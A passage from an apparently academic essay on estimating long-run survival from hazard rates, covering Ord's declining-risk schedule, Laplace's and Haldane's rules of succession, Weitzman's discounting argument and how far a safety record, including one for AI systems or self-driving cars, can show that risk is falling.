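Say we give 40% credence to Ord's schedule, where the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, and 60% to a constant 1% per century. The probability of permanent survival is 90.46% under Ord's schedule and zero under the constant risk, so the overall probability is $0.4\times0.9046$, or 36.2%.

The weights on the two hazards change over time, because a hazard is conditional on survival so far and the surviving worlds are increasingly those with the falling risk. If 400 of 1,000 worlds start on Ord's schedule and 600 with the constant risk, about 362 of the 400 and only four of the 600 are left after 500 centuries. Someone who knows only that their world has survived that long should therefore assign about 1.1% credence to the constant risk. Keeping the weights at 40% and 60% would wrongly suggest that the chance of surviving forever is zero,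 because the average hazard would never fall below 0.6% per century.

| Safe centuries so far | Chance of lasting this long | Credence in the constant 1% | Estimated hazard for the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60% | 1% |
| 50 | 72.5% | 50.1% | 0.50% |
| 100 | 58.1% | 37.8% | 0.38% |
| 200 | 44.2% | 18.2% | 0.18% |
| 500 | 36.6% | 1.1% | 0.011% |

The estimated hazards have a finite sum, and putting them into the product formula again gives a survival probability of 36.2%. But the estimate can be far from the true hazard. After 50 centuries the estimate is 0.50%, while the true hazard is either 1% or 0.005%. In the four constant-risk worlds that last 500 centuries, people estimate the hazard at 0.011% when it is actually 1%, more than 90 times as high.

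We can calculate the 36.2% before there is any record of survival to learn from, so it doesn't depend on whether surviving is ordinary evidence about the risk of extinction. Some philosophers doubt that it is, since nobody would be left to observe the alternative.

The chance of permanent survival is proportional to the credence in Ord's schedule. A 10% credence gives a 9.0% chance, and a 1% credence gives a 0.9% chance. Even a little credence in a summable path keeps the chance above zero, so that credence needs a supporting argument. Thorstad says the same of any claim that the risk will fall.

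### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose we know that the hazard is constant but have no idea of its size, and treat every value from zero to one as equally likely. The chance of surviving $n$ periods is the average of $(1-h)^n$ over all those values:

$$S(n) = \int_0^1 (1-h)^n\,dh = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

After $n$ safe periods, the estimated hazard for the next one is therefore

$$1-\frac{S(n+1)}{S(n)} = 1-\frac{n+1}{n+2} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

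This is Laplace's rule of succession. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902), Laplace applies it to 5,000 years of sunrises and gets odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow.

The estimated hazard declines harmonically, so the predicted chance of survival tends to zero as the horizon grows. After $n$ safe periods, the chance of $z$ more is $(n+1)/(n+z+1)$. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan calculated that after 100 successes, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next 1,000 trials all succeeding. He thought this result was "at variance with all our notions", although it followed from the assumptions.

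The theorem explains why the chance of permanent survival is zero. Every constant hazard above zero has an infinite sum, and the uniform prior (which spreads credence evenly before any evidence comes in) gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero. If we assume a constant hazard, permanent survival has a positive chance only if the prior gives positive probability to a hazard of exactly zero.

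The biologist J. B. S. Haldane did this in 1932, as Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. In the simplest version, half the prior probability goes to a hazard of exactly zero and the other half is spread evenly from zero to one. A zero hazard makes $n$ safe periods certain, whereas the even spread gives them a chance of only $1/(n+1)$. The credence left in a positive hazard is therefore

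$$\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}}{\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{n+1}} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

If the hazard is positive, its estimated value after $n$ safe periods is Laplace's $1/(n+2)$. Multiplying this by the probability that the hazard is positive, which is also $1/(n+2)$, gives an overall estimate of $1/(n+2)^2$, which is summable. These are the hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on from the section on rates of decline, where the chance of permanent survival was one half. It is one half here because that is the prior probability of a zero hazard. The two priors soon give very different forecasts. After ten safe periods, the chance of eleven more is 50% by Laplace's rule and 95.8% by Haldane's.

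With a smaller weight on zero, the difference takes longer to appear. If the weight is $q$, the estimate after $n$ safe periods is

$$\frac{1-q}{(n+2)(nq+1)}.$$

With $q=1\%$, the chance of catastrophe in the next period is 7.5% after ten periods of survival, close to the 8.3% given by Laplace's rule. After 10,000 periods, it is about one in a million, compared with one in 10,000 under Laplace's rule.

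Haldane had a physical reason for singling out one exact value. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, credit the general idea to earlier papers by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys. They describe Haldane's example of a primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Two random genes lie on different chromosomes in 11 cases out of 12, and genetics then predicts that they will separate exactly half the time. Singling out a hazard of exactly zero needs a comparable reason. The earlier example of an AI system with an 80% chance of having no hidden flaw gives such a reason, if nothing else can go wrong.

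Engineers who certify self-driving cars face the same choice of prior. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), some of their methods support claims that software is free of faults, while others only bound the chance of failure over a finite "confidence horizon". Because fatal accidents have already been recorded, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) assumes a failure rate above zero and makes "safe enough" the goal. A constant rate above zero rules out unlimited failure-free driving, but it may be low enough to make a failure unlikely within a car's lifetime.

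### Why the lowest hazard dominates the far future

The same mathematics arises when economists ask how much a benefit centuries away is worth today. A discount rate shrinks the value of future benefits just as a hazard rate shrinks the chance of survival, and nobody knows the right rate for the distant future. Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that one should average the discount factors (the fractions of value that remain) instead of the rates. Over time, the scenarios with high rates contribute almost nothing to this average, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible one.

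With hazards, suppose the rate is constant and equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% a year.

| Years from now | Chance of survival | Estimated hazard rate, given survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.37% |
| 100 | 75.4% | 0.21% |
| 1,000 | 42.4% | 0.036% |
| 10,000 | 12.3% | 0.010% |

By year 10,000 almost all the surviving worlds have the lowest rate. In general, the weight on a path with rate $\lambda_j$, relative to the path with the lowest rate $\lambda_1$, is

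$$\frac{p_j}{p_1}\,e^{-(\lambda_j-\lambda_1)t},$$

which goes to zero however large $p_j$ is.

Economists have disputed whether discount factors are the right quantity to average. That dispute doesn't arise for hazards, because the average of the survival probabilities is the probability of survival.

Weitzman's theorem doesn't settle whether permanent survival is possible, because it gives only the limit of the effective rate. That limit can be zero while survival still goes to zero. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post, explains an example due to Sozou, in which the unknown constant hazard rate has the prior density $\tfrac1k e^{-\lambda/k}$. Its average is $k$, and low rates are more likely than high ones. Averaging over it gives

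$$S(t) = \int_0^\infty \frac1k\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

With $k=1\%$ a year, the chance of survival is 50% after a century and 9.1% after a millennium. A hazard rate known to be 1% would give 36.8% and 0.005%, so uncertainty makes a long future much more likely. The estimated rate, $k/(1+kt)$, goes to zero, but its decline is harmonic, as in Laplace's rule, so the chance of surviving forever is zero.

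### A falling estimate and a falling risk

In the examples from Laplace and Sozou, the estimated hazard falls forever, although no possible world becomes safer, because longer survival makes the dangerous worlds less likely. Under Ord's schedule, the hazard itself falls because people act to reduce it.

The distinction doesn't affect a bet on the next period, since the estimate is the right number to use either way, but it matters for deciding what to do. A long safe record can lower the estimate without showing that a government's safeguards have worked or that it can relax them. The record shows only how the world fared with the safeguards in place, and relaxing them changes the hazard.

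*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for self-driving cars. A car that has driven safely through autumn and winter will meet a different mix of situations in spring and summer, even on the same roads. To use the safe record as evidence after the change, the paper explicitly assumes, with a stated level of confidence, that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one.

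The safety record of old systems supports claims about new ones only as far as assessors are confident that the new ones are no more dangerous. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that the annual hazard from today's AI systems is below 0.1%, and 70% sure that the next generation is no more dangerous. They can then be at least 69% sure ($0.99+0.70-1$) that the next generation's annual hazard is also below 0.1%. More safe years with the old systems could raise this minimum to 70% at most, so any further confidence has to come from evidence about the new ones.

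Humanity's own record has the same limitation. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, Ord notes that humans have survived natural risks for about 2,000 centuries, and concludes that those risks must be below about one in 1,000 per century. At 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be about two in a billion. But he thinks the risks humanity creates for itself became serious only with nuclear weapons, so the record for those risks is only about 80 years long. Laplace's rule turns 80 safe years into an estimate of 1.2% a year. That estimate depends heavily on the rule's uniform prior, which puts the risk at 50% a year before any evidence.

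### What a finite record cannot show

A safe record can rule out a high floor on the hazard, but no record is long enough to rule out every floor above zero. At a constant hazard of $3/n$, the chance of surviving $n$ periods is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. A thousand safe years are therefore strong evidence against a constant risk of 0.3% a year or more, but a constant risk of 0.01% a year would produce the same record 90% of the time. Ruling out a floor of $f$ with this much confidence takes about $3/f$ periods.

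It is even harder to tell from a record how the hazard will decline. The following schedules all start at 1% a year:

- a geometric decline of 1% a year, $0.01\times0.99^{t-1}$, which is summable
- a harmonic decline, $1/(99+t)$
- a decline to a floor of 0.1%, $0.001+0.009\times0.99^{t-1}$

| | Geometric | Harmonic | With a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard in year 10 | 0.91% | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Hazard in year 20 | 0.83% | 0.84% | 0.84% |
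| Survival after 20 years | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| Survival after 1,000 years | 36.7% | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Survival after 10,000 years | 36.7% | 1.0% | 0.002% |
| Permanent survival | 36.7% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who began with equal credence in all three would, after 20 safe years, assign 33.4% to the geometric decline and 33.3% to each of the others. The 20-year survival rates for the geometric decline and the decline with a floor differ by only 0.15 percentage points, so an observer would have to watch about 250,000 copies of the world for that difference to be twice as large as the expected random error in the count.

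Even an exact record of the hazard in every past year wouldn't show whether the sum of all hazards, past and future, is finite. However long the record is, the hazard could be zero in every later year, which would make the sum finite, or 0.1% in every later year, which would make it infinite. Any conclusion about permanent survival drawn from past hazards therefore requires assumptions about what makes them fall and whether that cause will continue.

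### Evidence about causes

Laplace saw this limit in his own rule. After giving the odds for the sunrise, he added that they are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can now interrupt it. De Morgan likewise called the rule's probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge could raise. For a catastrophe, other knowledge can also lower the probability of survival, for example if engineers discover that all the safeguards share a flaw.

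Knowing the mechanism can make a short record informative, because the mechanism's parts can fail without causing a catastrophe. In the backup scheme from the section on what could make the hazard fall, people add a copy each time the elapsed time grows fivefold, and the hazard is summable if each copy's annual chance of failure is below 20%. Engineers who watch 100 copies for ten years and see about 100 failures can estimate that chance at about 10%, with a standard error of one percentage point. Ten years of routine data are then enough to show that the chance is below 20%.

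The data do not show that the copies will keep failing independently or that people will keep adding them, so both assumptions need separate evidence. Engineers can look for shared components and test how copies respond to the same attack, and historians can study how long institutions have kept up similar work. Common-mode risk, the chance that one event destroys every copy, is the hardest to check because failures of single copies provide no information about it.

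It also helps to know whether the source of a risk has ended. If a danger comes only from one type of weapon, and people destroy every example and make rebuilding impossible, the hazard falls to zero without a long decline. A pause doesn't have this effect if someone can restart the work.

Gan's takeoff policy shows how much can depend on this. Suppose we give 50% credence to the danger ending with the takeoff (an 8% total risk), 30% to safety research continuing to reduce it afterwards (39%), and 20% to the hazard staying where it was. The chance of permanent survival is then

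$$0.5\times0.92 + 0.3\times0.61 + 0.2\times0 \approx 64\%.$$

Eliminating all risk during the takeoff but leaving later hazards unchanged would raise the chance of survival to about 70%. Learning that the danger ends with the takeoff would raise it to 92%.
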